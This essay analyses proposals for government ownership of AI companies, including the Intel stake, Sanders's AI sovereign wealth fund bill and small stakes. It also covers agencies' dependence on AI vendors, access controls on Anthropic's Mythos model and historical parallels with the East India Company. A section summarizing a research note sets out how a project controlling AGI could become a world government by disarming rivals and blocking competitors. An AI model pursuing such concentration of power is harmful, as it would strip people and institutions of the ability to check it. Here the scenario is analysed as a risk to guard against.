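A share is a claim on a company's profits, but its owner receives cash only when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells the share. Most shares also carry one vote. Shareholders elect the directors and approve mergers and changes to the company's charter. They don't normally vote on whether to release a model or what its Spec should contain. The directors can decide those things or hire a chief executive who will, so a shareholder who wants to influence those decisions needs enough votes to elect directors.

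Companies can separate these rights by issuing several classes of shares. Founders often keep a class with extra votes, which lets them outvote investors who own most of the company. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) lists founder control among the main features of Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing. An investor with few shares can also bargain for a board seat or the right to see internal information.

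A "golden share" gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, however little of the company the holder owns. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought US Steel in June 2025, the US government received a golden share that lets the President stop US Steel from moving its headquarters or sending production abroad, among other things. That September, US Steel reportedly dropped a plan to stop processing steel at an Illinois plant after officials threatened to use the veto. A golden share in an AI company could let the government veto the release of new models or changes to the Spec.

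### The Intel stake

The US government's August 2025 deal with Intel needed no new money from Congress and gave the government little say in the company. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing for investors, the government's $8.9 billion consisted of $5.7 billion in grants that the Biden administration had already agreed to pay for chip factories and $3.2 billion from a programme to make secure chips for the government. The Commerce Department released the money on the condition that Intel issue up to 433.3 million new shares to the government at a discount to the market price.

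The US government's shares in Intel carry voting rights, although OPB's *Intel agrees to give US government $8.9B stake in its company* (2025) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said they would not. The Commerce Department must normally vote for the board's nominees and proposals, which strengthens the board against the other shareholders. The department can vote freely only on a breach of the agreement, anything that would seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government, and anything that would keep Intel from meeting its obligations under the deal.

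The government also received warrants, which are options to buy about 240 million more shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's stake in its contract chipmaking business falls below 51 percent within five years. If Intel sold that business while its shares were trading at $50, the government could buy $12 billion of stock for $4.8 billion, mostly at the expense of other shareholders. The warrants therefore discourage a sale without giving the government a veto.

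The deal has gone well financially. By July 2026 the stake was worth tens of billions of dollars, according to Sebastian Mallaby on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. By contrast, the government lost about $10 billion when it sold its shares in General Motors, according to OPB. It had put nearly $50 billion into the carmaker during the financial crisis for roughly 60 percent of its shares.

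The terms of the Intel deal do not let the government run the company, but the politics of the deal are harder to defend. About two weeks before it, Trump publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Intel then gave shares to the administration, which controlled its grants, and Trump dropped the demand. Critics who fear cronyism can point to that sequence.

### Offers of a small stake

On June 5, 2026, Trump told reporters that the government might take shares in AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. "You make them a partnership in this revolution," he said (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Later that month, he argued that such stakes would make Americans rich (Hale, 2026, *'It would make 'em rich'*). He seems not to have proposed a percentage or any voting terms.

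OpenAI had already suggested a Public Wealth Fund in April, in a 13-page policy paper called *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026). According to a summary on the website corsummit, AI companies would provide part of the fund's starting money, and the fund would invest in AI companies and a wide range of other businesses. Every citizen would have a stake. The paper left much undecided, and a critic at Tech Policy Press called it a "policymercial", meaning marketing presented as policy proposals.

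In July, Altman made his idea more specific, suggesting that each leading AI company give 5 percent of its shares to a US sovereign fund, according to a *Financial Times* story summarized by Moon (2026) in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. Such a fund would gain a lot if the government favoured one laboratory, whereas the fund proposed in April would gain little because it would invest across the whole economy.

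Altman said he wanted Americans to share in AI's gains. Mallaby mentioned other possible motives, including government contracts and Trump's friendship. Zuckerman, in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic may want insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their own trouble making a profit. Anthropic has reason to want better relations with Washington. It told prospective investors that its clashes with the government could disrupt its wider business, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Says Government Tensions Could Hurt Its Business* (2026).

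Anthropic has not followed OpenAI's example. In early July, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that there had been no talks about a stake. On October 18 the company committed 5 percent of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which AP's *Anthropic Commits 5% of its Stock to a New 'Public Benefit' Fund* (2026) describes as a new entity within the company. The government gets none of these shares. Anthropic says the fund is structured so that its stake will increase as the company grows.

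Elon Musk urged Anthropic to give shares directly to the public and then promised SpaceX stock to every American child. Anthropic would not say whether its own fund would give shares to Americans (Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin, *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, 2026). By early December, none of the three companies Trump had named appeared to have agreed to a federal stake.

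### Sanders's plan for half

Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company and to vote its shares. He introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* on June 18. It would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in revenue from AI models, AI data centres, the chips and equipment for them, or advanced robotics. Companies that also do other business, such as Google, would have to separate their AI business within 90 days.

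The tax works by creating new shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund, so that the fund held half. It would do this for every class of share, so founders with extra votes could not keep control by giving the fund only shares with fewer votes. Whenever the company later issued a share to an investor or employee, it would have to issue another to the fund, although Sanders calls the tax one-time.

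A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares and choose as many directors as the shares allowed. The commission and its directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. Shareholders could not sue a director for putting those goals ahead of profit. The commission would publish its votes at least every quarter. It could not use its shares to coordinate the behaviour of competing companies.

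Each year Congress could spend up to 5 percent of the fund's average market value, less running costs, on direct payments and services such as health care and housing. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* estimates that this would initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, which is just over $1,000 for each of the country's roughly 342 million residents. Raising the cash would be harder, because the payments must not force the fund to sell its shares and many AI companies pay little or nothing in dividends. Fortune reported that Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter.

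Roll Call (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress, but noted that public sharing of AI profits had support in the industry and in both parties. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. The Democrats' midterm victory may help him get a hearing, but Trump could still veto the bill.

### What the stakes would be worth

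Anthropic's stock-market listing provides a value for comparing small and large government stakes. The company began trading on November 19 at a value of $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO* (2026). The table assumes that this value would not change when the government received its shares. This is optimistic, since investors might well sell.

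| | 5% without votes | 50% with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Total value | $75 billion | $750 billion |
| Value per US resident | About $220 | About $2,200 |
| Yearly payment at 5% of value | About $11 | About $110 |
| Directors | None | Up to about half |
| Mergers and charter changes | No say | Can usually block them |
| Model releases and the Spec | No say | Only through directors |

With the smaller stake of 5 percent, the public could decide how to spend the money and perhaps when to sell the shares. Voting rights would add little influence, since the public could not outvote founders who control the company.

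With the larger stake, the public could veto most shareholder decisions and would often win votes, because many small shareholders don't vote. But if all the other shareholders voted against it, the vote would be tied. *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a platform by the Michigan Senate candidate Abdul El-Sayed, would avoid such ties by giving publicly appointed or elected directors a one-seat majority on the board of every frontier AI company. They could then approve or stop a release even if every other director disagreed.

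### When the owner also makes the rules

A government that owns part of an AI company has a conflict of interest, and each further role it takes on makes the conflict worse. Suppose it owns 5 percent of Anthropic, and a regulator thinks the next model might help people make biological weapons. If delaying the model's release by six months cut the company's value by 10 percent, the government would lose $7.5 billion. That is about a thousandth of what it spends in a year, so the money alone should not sway an honest regulator. If the government owned half the company, it would lose $75 billion.

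The government is also a customer, so its shares in Anthropic may rise in value if an agency gives the company a large contract and fall if the agency switches to a rival. A rival with no federal shareholder will suspect favouritism even when the agency has chosen the better model. The rival may then offer the government shares of its own, which could explain why Altman wants every leading company to give the same 5 percent.

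A government that regulates a company can raise or lower the value of its own shares in it. Intel warned investors in 2025 that the government might become its largest shareholder while also having "substantial additional powers" over the laws that affect the company, and that this could scare off business partners. Abdullahi (2026) raises the same conflict of interest over the proposed stake in OpenAI in *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*.

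The conflict would be strongest if the government needed the money. More than four-fifths of federal revenue now comes from personal income and payroll taxes, mostly on wages. If AI replaced many workers, that revenue would shrink, and the government might have to use AI profits to pay for pensions and hospitals. A regulator who delayed a model would then be reducing the money available for them. OpenAI has already suggested, in its April paper, moving taxes from wages toward company profits and capital gains.

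Voters might not want the delay either. Alaska has paid residents a dividend from its oil fund for decades, and the size of the payment is a regular issue in state elections. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. People who received a similar cheque from AI companies might punish a politician whose safety rules made it smaller.

The federal corporate tax already takes 21 percent of taxable profits, a much larger share than Altman offered, and the government still regulates the companies that pay it, which is a good reply to part of this argument. But the tax applies to whichever company earns the profits. If a newcomer takes OpenAI's customers, the government can tax the newcomer's profits, while a fund that owns OpenAI shares loses money. Shares therefore give officials an extra reason to protect the leading companies. This is an inference from incentives, and the government's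 Intel stake is too recent to show how strongly regulators respond to them.

Voting shares could also strengthen public control. A director can ask about any project at any time, including the internal models that outside testers miss in *AI 2027*, while a regulator usually sees what the law requires the company to submit and can be years behind the technology. Directors can also replace a chief executive, which a regulator usually can't do. Directors might come to side with the company, as regulators sometimes do, but under Sanders's bill the public could at least see how the commission had voted.

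Much would then depend on who controlled the commission. Under the bill, the Senate majority leader would draw up the lists of candidates for four seats and the Speaker of the House for the other three. Sanders describes the lists as bipartisan, but a party that controlled both chambers would write all of them, though no more than four members could belong to that party. The President would choose from the lists and could remove a member only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court has been narrowing Congress's power to protect officials from removal in this way. If the protection failed, a president could put his own people in up to half the board seats at every large AI company.

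A government could avoid some of these problems by separating money from control. Taxes bring in money without tying the government to particular companies, while a golden share gives it a veto without a financial reason to approve every release. A small non-voting stake gives officials a reason to favour the company but no say in what it does, so it is probably the worst of these designs for safety.

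### The case for public ownership, and against it

On the left, Sanders argues for public ownership on the grounds that AI companies built their models from the work of millions of people, who therefore deserve a share of the profits and a say in what happens next. His bill quotes OpenAI and Anthropic in support of some kind of public fund. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that if machines do more of the work, most wealth will go to whoever owns them, so it will have to be spread through ownership instead of wages. That argument supports wide ownership but not necessarily government ownership. Giving every resident shares directly, as Musk has promised to do for children, would also spread ownership.

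Some people on the left, including Ackerman, want the state to own the companies outright. Full ownership would remove private shareholders who profit from a risky release, but the government would still want the revenue. Full ownership would also give whoever ran the government complete control of the companies.

Trump's version of shared gains requires much less of the companies, and it has divided his own side. In *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes*, Kyrylenko (2026) argues from the right that government stakes would concentrate still more power in Washington. This objection is serious given the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. The administration blacklisted the company for refusing a contract term, and it could have done more to Anthropic if it had held half the seats on its board.

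Libertarians object to Sanders's bill on principle. Reason (2026) describes it as a seizure of property combined with a new system of regulation. Calling the transfer a tax may be an attempt to avoid the constitutional rule that the government must pay for property it takes, and the companies would test that in court. Columbia Gorge News reports that other critics expect American companies to fall behind foreign rivals or move abroad. The bill would still treat many companies that moved as American, but it could not stop people from founding new ones elsewhere.

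The continuing tax on new shares may be an even bigger problem. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half owned by the fund and half by private shareholders, and it needs $10 billion from new investors. The money raises its value to $110 billion. The fund must still own half, so its holding rises from $50 billion to $55 billion. The new investors need $10 billion worth of shares, which leaves $45 billion for the existing private shareholders, who lose $5 billion so that the company can raise $10 billion. AI companies that need a lot of capital would have a strong reason to borrow instead, because the bill doesn't tax debt. Companies with large debts are more likely to need rescuing.

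### Falling shares and the bailout argument

AI shares fell sharply in the autumn of 2026. An index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month* (December 2026). The fall revived an argument about whether the government would rescue AI companies that ran out of money.

On November 20 the Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, asked Democrats to rule out public money for the AI industry under any circumstances. Its press release, *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026), came out as Nvidia's shares were falling, according to Common Dreams' *‘Not One Dollar’* (2026). In August the group's Jeff Hauser and Dylan Gyauch-Lewis had argued in *An AI Bailout Will Be a ‘Which Side Are You On’ Moment* (2026) that Democrats could build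 a lasting majority if they refused to save Altman, Musk and the rest of the industry.

Some campaigners now use the word "bailout" very broadly. In *How Congress's Permitting Bill Doubles as an AI Bailout*, Gyauch-Lewis and Scherer (2026) apply it to the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act, which they say is full of gifts to the AI industry. Those provisions may be bad policy, but a bailout usually means saving a company that can't pay its debts, and Anthropic had completed the largest share offering on record less than a week earlier.

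The campaigners have better evidence that companies have thought about government support. *No Bailouts for the AI Billionaires*, a campaign letter from The People United, notes that OpenAI's finance chief urged a federal "backstop" for data-centre debt. She soon said that "backstop" was the wrong word, and Altman said that OpenAI did not want government guarantees for its data centres. The letter treats OpenAI's offer of shares as another sign that the company wants a rescue, which is possible but unproven.

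Whether shares expose taxpayers to losses depends on how the government gets them. Sanders's office says that if AI companies lose value, the companies will bear the loss. This is true in that the public would have paid nothing for its shares, whereas it paid nearly $50 billion for its stake in General Motors. But a 25 percent fall would still take $1.75 trillion off a $7 trillion fund and eventually cut each resident's payment by about $250 a year. People who had come to rely on the money would want the government to act.

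Sanders's bill forbids the fund from rescuing a failing company, but Congress could still rescue one with other money, and the pressure to do so could be intense. Hoffman and colleagues report that Anthropic's filing listed $417 billion in future leases for compute and infrastructure. If a company with commitments that large failed, the owners of its data centres and their lenders could be in financial trouble too. Shareholders are paid last in a bankruptcy, so the public's half of the company might be worth nothing, and politicians could present a rescue as a way to protect everyone's savings.

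If the government had to rescue an AI company, taking shares in return would at least give the public part of any recovery. The Revolving Door Project instead wants the government to rule out a rescue before any company asks for one. That could make investors more careful, but only if they believed the government would keep its word. They would have less reason to believe this about a company whose models the government needed for its own work.

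## Companies that take on the work of the state

A company can merge with a government without a joint committee, a takeover or federal shareholding if officials come to need it for work the state used to do itself. States normally keep some work for themselves, such as spying, defence, writing rules and deciding who may possess dangerous things. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies took on a small part of each.

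### How an agency comes to depend on a vendor

Suppose a benefits office buys a model to read disability claims and flag the doubtful ones. At first, clerks check every flag. The model is usually right, so the office doesn't replace clerks who retire, and after five years few people there have ever judged a claim unaided. Then the vendor releases a new version that treats a missing medical form as a sign of fraud, a rule no official chose, and thousands of honest claimants wait months longer for their money. The office would have to hire and train hundreds of clerks to go back to judging claims without a model. It could switch vendors, but the new vendor's model would make its own mistakes.

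Federal agencies' reported use of AI more than doubled between 2023 and 2024, according to *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Some agencies sought out AI, and in other cases vendors approached them. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which buys for the rest of the government, arranged for agencies to use OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for a dollar for the first year, and Google's for 47 cents. The companies presumably expect to charge more once agencies have built their work around the models. Many uses are still narrow. GAO describes one project to automate medical imaging for veterans and another that searches publications for signs of polio outbreaks.

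Agencies have also lost many of the people who could check a vendor's work. More than 19,500 technology, data and telecommunications employees left the federal government in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agencies lost around 20,000 tech workers last year* (2026). They left during President Trump's campaign to shrink the workforce and were not replaced by AI, and the agencies that lost the most were soon hiring again. An agency without experts is in a weak position with its vendors. Officials told GAO that they had trouble finding data scientists to evaluate contractors' proposals, and GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) adds that the agencies did not regularly collect lessons from earlier purchases.

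The administration is relying partly on the vendors to help replace departed staff. In December 2025 it launched the US Tech Force, which aims to hire about 1,000 early-career technologists for two years each. They will work with senior managers whom OPM, the government's personnel office, describes as "sourced directly from industry". FedScoop reported that these managers take unpaid leave from their companies, and that by May the programme had made about 200 hires, of whom only about ten had started. By June it had 37 partner companies, including the AI firms Scale AI and Cognition AI, according to MeriTalk's *OPM Expands Tech Force With 9 New Industry Partners*. Even at full strength, the Tech Force would replace only about one in twenty of the people who left.

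Some evidence suggests that vendors' terms are becoming the government's rules. *The NSA's Continued Use of Anthropic* (George Washington University, 2026) describes how Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law expert, studies the way contracts between the Pentagon and technology companies increasingly set the rules for military AI in place of laws or regulations. The Pentagon noticed this and fought Anthropic over two such rules. A civilian agency with few experts might not notice, especially if the rule came from a model's training and appeared in no contract. The Department of Veterans Affairs normally has to publish a proposed change to its claims rules and take public comments, but a vendor can change how its model reads claims with a software update.

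It is harder to show that agencies can't leave their suppliers. In another study, GAO found that 11 of 24 agencies had run into new technical problems, such as making systems work together, when they used several cloud vendors, which gives them a reason to stay with one. The best-known case is the National Security Agency (NSA), which was using Anthropic's Mythos Preview in April 2026 even though its parent department had called the company a supply-chain risk. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) concluded that the government's need for cybersecurity seemed to outweigh the feud with Anthropic. But Anthropic released Mythos Preview after the blacklisting, so the NSA wanted a new product that was better than anything else it could buy, rather than being stuck with an old supplier. That kind of dependence may end when a competitor catches up.

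### Who may use Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Instead, it offered the model to organizations that maintain important software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven other launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and reports that more than 40 other organizations had access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in free use. The programme let partners fix flaws in their software before attackers got similar models. By June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

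At first, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect American banks and power plants from hackers, did not have Mythos, according to Axios' *CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). A bank got the model before CISA did. Anthropic had briefed CISA on what Mythos could do, and it is unclear why the agency went without it. The agency had lost more than a third of its staff and may have been slow to ask.

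In late April, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give 120 companies access to the model, according to The Star's *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access* (2026). The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, which apparently counts only the new companies, gave the reasons as security and compute. The compute objection makes sense if officials feared that more customers would slow the model for agencies already using it. About five weeks later, after working with the government, Anthropic announced that it would add about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. It chose organizations whose software could cause a catastrophe if compromised. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

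Then the government took over the choice for a few weeks. Its June order against Fable 5 also covered Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, and some of the NSA's own analysts lost access, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The agency's red teams, which attack its networks to find weaknesses, reportedly had authority to use Mythos only through Project Glasswing, which Anthropic ran, so the government's order against the company stopped their testing. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reported that on June 26 officials allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions. By July CISA was using Mythos too, according to *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code* (Stanciuc, 2026).

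By November, Anthropic was running something like a licensing office. Security teams and life scientists apply to its verification programmes, and those it approves can use Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The public can buy the same underlying model under the name Fable 5.2, with safeguards that block or limit risky work, so approval mainly gives applicants permission to do such work. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to monitor for misuse.

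Governments usually do this sort of licensing. An American laboratory that wants to keep the most dangerous pathogens must register with a federal programme and can request a review if refused, whereas a hospital that Anthropic turns down has no such right. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, which have all invested in Anthropic, were launch partners in Glasswing. They would belong on any sensible list because so much of the world's software runs on their products, but a public office would have had to deal openly with the conflict of interest.

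In Anthropic's defence, somebody had to choose who got access, and no government office was ready to. Anthropic's control over access may also be short-lived. In June it expected many other companies to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months. Organizations and criminals refused by one company could then try another.

### Engineers at the NSA and executives in uniform

About half a dozen Anthropic engineers were working inside the NSA in June 2026, according to a *Financial Times* story summarized in Tom's Hardware's *NSA using Claude Mythos for 'offensive cyber operations,' report claims* (2026). They were helping it use Claude Mythos and adapt the model to special purposes. The newspaper's sources expected the model to be useful for breaking into the networks of countries such as China and Iran, but did not know whether the engineers had helped with any operation.

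Intelligence agencies have long had contractors on site, so the presence of six Anthropic engineers is not a major change in itself. It matters more if the agency's own staff never learn to adapt the model themselves. The work is also very hard for outsiders to follow. Senator Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told a journalist that Warner had misunderstood and that the work was part of an authorized test of internal networks, Defense One reported. If a senator with access to secret briefings can misunderstand such work, newspapers and voters have little chance of judging it.

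In June 2025 the US Army also made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in a new reserve unit, Detachment 201. The U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025) identifies them as the technology chiefs of Meta and the defence software company Palantir, OpenAI's chief product officer, and a former OpenAI research chief who was advising another AI company. The Army added three more executives a year later, none from a frontier laboratory, and the Navy plans a similar scheme, according to Task & Purpose's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives as Navy plans to follow suit* (2026).

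The officers keep their civilian careers. According to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026), the first group influenced the Army's work on munitions supplies, investment in its factories, autonomous systems and defence against drones. Officials and analysts worried about conflicts of interest because some of the officers' companies sell to the military. In DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026), an Army spokesman said that the officers must stay out of anything that affects their finances, that lawyers review each task, and that the law bars the officers from choosing vendors. Palantir's executive, for example, may not work on AI programmes as a reservist.

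These are real safeguards, but the public can't check them because the officers' financial disclosures are confidential. They also can't prevent an officer who never sees a contract from persuading generals that a problem needs software, which the Army will then buy from somebody. Still, seven part-time, mid-ranking advisers have far less power over the Army than a supplier whose product it uses every day.

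### Cloud companies as informal regulators

AI laboratories also depend on cloud companies. The Cairo Review suggests that cloud companies may become "quasi-regulators" of frontier AI, and that control over releases may be divided among laboratories, cloud companies and governments. Anthropic sold Mythos Preview through its own service and those of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. A cloud company can suspend a customer or warn officials about one, as Amazon reportedly did before the Fable 5 restriction.

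Cloud companies have used this power before, even against a state. In January 2021 Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, and a judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some cloud and AI services, after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft decided which uses to prohibit without direction from any legislature. The unit reportedly planned to move the data to Amazon, so the effect of Microsoft's decision depended on whether Amazon would also refuse.

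Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop their own AI models, so reporting a laboratory or restricting its model may help them sell theirs. An official regulator can have bad motives too, but it generally has to give reasons, which a court can review.

### From AI developer to world government

In the extreme case, a company would do everything a state does. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a Forethought research note by the philosopher William MacAskill, considers how the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. MacAskill does not intend to continue this line of work.

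The argument assumes that the project knows how to make AI follow instructions. The project must then decide whose instructions the AI will follow, and the obvious choice is to give its governing board final authority, including over later changes to the Spec. The board would command every AGI the project built. If the AGIs quickly led to superintelligence, the project might automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. It could still give power back, for example by publishing its model weights, but nobody could force it to.

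How likely this is depends on how fast AI improves, how long the fast improvement lasts, and how much of it the leading project can manage without outsiders. If the leader is only a few months ahead and progress takes years, its competitors will probably keep up. If progress stalls soon after AI matches human experts, the leader will have a very profitable product but no way to disarm China. And if the leader still needs other people's chips and data centres, its suppliers can refuse to help. MacAskill claims only that nobody can rule out all three conditions holding.

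The third condition does not hold today. Anthropic rents much of its compute and has close competitors. It reports that its Fable 5.2 scored 69.9 percent on a software engineering test, compared with 65.5 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored slightly higher than Fable 5.2 on a test of business tasks. But these figures can't settle whether the condition will hold later, because the argument is about what happens after AI takes over AI research, when a lead of a few months might matter much more.

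Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to become a world government. The government of the company's home country starts with far more force than the company, can monitor it, and can take it over or threaten to. A national project has no government above it, although other countries could threaten war or withhold parts needed to make chips.

Yet MacAskill would prefer governments to own the first AGI project. A company's AGI would probably obey the chief executive or the board, and the company's largest shareholders are a tiny part of humanity. He also expects that a government would seize a successful private project, hastily and without its allies. A private project is therefore the least likely to lead to a world government, but would probably lead to the worst one if it did. Which matters more depends on how reliably the government would step in.

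His preferred project is a coalition of democracies under a temporary agreement, in which each country holds a fixed share of the votes. He argues that one person, one vote would be dangerous because a country might use AI to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, to win control. He would give authoritarian countries little formal power but offer all outsiders large benefits and credible promises to respect their sovereignty.

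MacAskill defends leaving out most of humanity partly by arithmetic. Going from one ruler to 100 million represented people adds eight orders of magnitude, while going from hundreds of millions to 8 billion adds only about one more. This works as a rough measure of how many moral views a government might include, but it is a much less persuasive answer to the billions of people outside the coalition, who would have no vote over a body that could rule them. All these preferences are also conditional, since he asks only what the possibility of a world government counts in favour of, not which project would be best overall.

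### The East India Company

A company has governed a large part of the world before. Elizabeth I chartered the English East India Company in 1600 and gave it a monopoly of English trade with Asia. Charles II later let it build forts, run courts, mint coins, and make war and peace with non-Christian rulers. The company defeated the Mughal emperor and his allies in battle, and in 1765 he granted it the right to collect taxes in Bengal and two neighbouring provinces, which had far more people than Britain. By the early nineteenth century the company had an army of about 200,000 men, most of them Indian.

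The British government had the stronger navy and could in principle have abolished the company at any time, as MacAskill expects a government to do with a dangerous AI company. It took 85 years from Parliament's first serious attempt at control in 1773 to the end of company rule:

| Year | What Parliament did |
|---|---|
| 1773 | Lent the company £1.4 million and passed an act that named a governor-general and his council, created a royal court in Calcutta, and made the directors show ministers their letters from India |
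| 1784 | Created a Board of Control, through which ministers could direct the company's government and wars |
| 1813 | Ended its monopoly of trade with India, except in tea |
| 1833 | Ended its trade altogether but left it governing India |
| 1853 | Opened its civil service to competitive examination and let the Crown appoint some directors |
| 1858 | Transferred India to the Crown after the great rebellion of 1857 |

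Millions of people may have died in the Bengal famine of 1769–70 while the company went on collecting taxes, but Parliament passed the first act in response to the company's near-bankruptcy in 1772. The government had a financial reason to keep the company in business, because the company had been paying it £400,000 a year since 1767. Many members of Parliament also owned stock in the company. In 1783 the House of Commons passed a bill to put the company under commissioners chosen by Parliament, but the company campaigned against it and George III had the House of Lords defeat it. The company supported the milder act of 1784.

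Some of this could happen again with AI companies. A government might rescue a company it depends on for revenue or essential work, and executives might agree to supervision they had helped to design. Ministers also had to rely on the East India Company for information. A letter to Calcutta and its reply could take a year, so they often learned about a war after it had started. Officials can now reach an American data centre in hours, but without experts of their own they would still need the AI company to explain what its models were doing.

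The East India Company ruled territory on the other side of the world with its own soldiers. An AI company has no territory or army, and its offices and data centres are mostly in places where police can enter with a warrant. That makes a defiant AI company much easier to stop, provided the police and army don't depend on its models.

Parliament had the advantage in another respect. The company's privileges came from a charter, which Parliament renewed for 20 years at a time from 1793. Each renewal forced a public debate and let Parliament take some of those privileges away. An AI company is an ordinary corporation with no expiry date, and it can survive the loss of a government contract, as Anthropic did. A licence to train frontier models would give legislators a similar chance to change the terms if it lapsed every few years, since AI is developing much too quickly for 20-year terms.

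When the British government took over the East India Company's rule of India in 1858, Indians still could not vote for the Parliament that ruled them, and their taxes went on paying the dividends that the 1833 act had promised to the company's shareholders. Transferring power from a company to a government gives citizens more say only if they have a say in that government.

### Can the state take the work back?

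Governments have always hired contractors, and most contractors never come close to governing. Contracts end, ministries change suppliers, and sometimes the state takes the work back. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, Congress ended private passenger screening at most American airports, and within about a year a new federal agency had hired tens of thousands of screeners to replace the contractors. AI contracts can end too, as when several agencies dropped Claude in early 2026.

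This reply is strong for ordinary uses of AI in 2026, such as drafting emails, where one model can easily replace another. It is weaker when an agency has built its work around one model, and even the Pentagon allowed up to six months to remove Claude from its systems. In the airport example, Congress could take over screening because plenty of people could learn the job and many private screeners could change employers. If a model had done the work for ten years, there might be nobody left who could train new staff.

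Changing vendors also does not return the work to the state. An agency that can replace Anthropic with OpenAI may still be unable to operate without either, and citizens would still depend on a private company's model for their benefits or their defence.

SpaceX is the clearest example of a supplier that a government could not easily refuse. In June 2025 Trump threatened to cancel the government contracts of Elon Musk's companies, and Musk replied that SpaceX would begin retiring Dragon, the only American spacecraft then regularly taking astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew the threat within hours, and NASA kept flying on Dragon. Neither the government nor SpaceX could easily do without the other, even though the government owned no part of the company.

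Similar signs would show that an AI contract had become hard to reverse. An agency might accept a steep price rise without seeking other bids, or the government might exempt a vendor from a law because enforcing it would interrupt essential work. The NSA's use of Mythos looks a little like such an exemption, but a few months' use of one new model is too little evidence to tell.

An agency could test how much it depends on a vendor's model before a crisis by switching the model off for a week and doing the work with its own staff, then using a different vendor's model for another week. A benefits office that fell only a few days behind could still bargain with its vendor. If it could not pay people at all, the vendor could set the terms of the next contract, even if the current contract gave the office the right to cancel.

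## How a merger could concentrate power

When an agency can no longer do without a vendor's model, officials lose some of their power to a company. The public may lose more if the company and the government merge, because both can become harder to resist. The argument for this has four parts. First, a merger leaves fewer separate organizations that can refuse to cooperate. Second, the merged body would combine the state's right to use force with AI that does the work of soldiers and officials, so it would depend on fewer people who might disobey. Third, its income would come from AI instead of from citizens' wages. Fourth, it could hide its decisions from voters and courts. If all of this is true, people would have less leverage over the merged body than over a strong company, which has no police, or a strong state, which still needs people to staff it.

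Power today is unequal but fairly spread out. Hadshar (2025) points out in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns as much as 1 percent, and over 2 billion people live in electoral democracies.

### Separate bodies can refuse separately

Suppose a president wants AI to search the private messages of his opponents' staff for anything embarrassing. He needs a laboratory to supply a model that will do it, a cloud company to run the model, a telephone company to hand over the messages and an intelligence agency to manage the work. Suppose also that each of the four refuses with probability 0.3, whatever the others do. All four agree with probability 0.7⁴, or 24 percent, so the plan has a 76 percent chance of failing.

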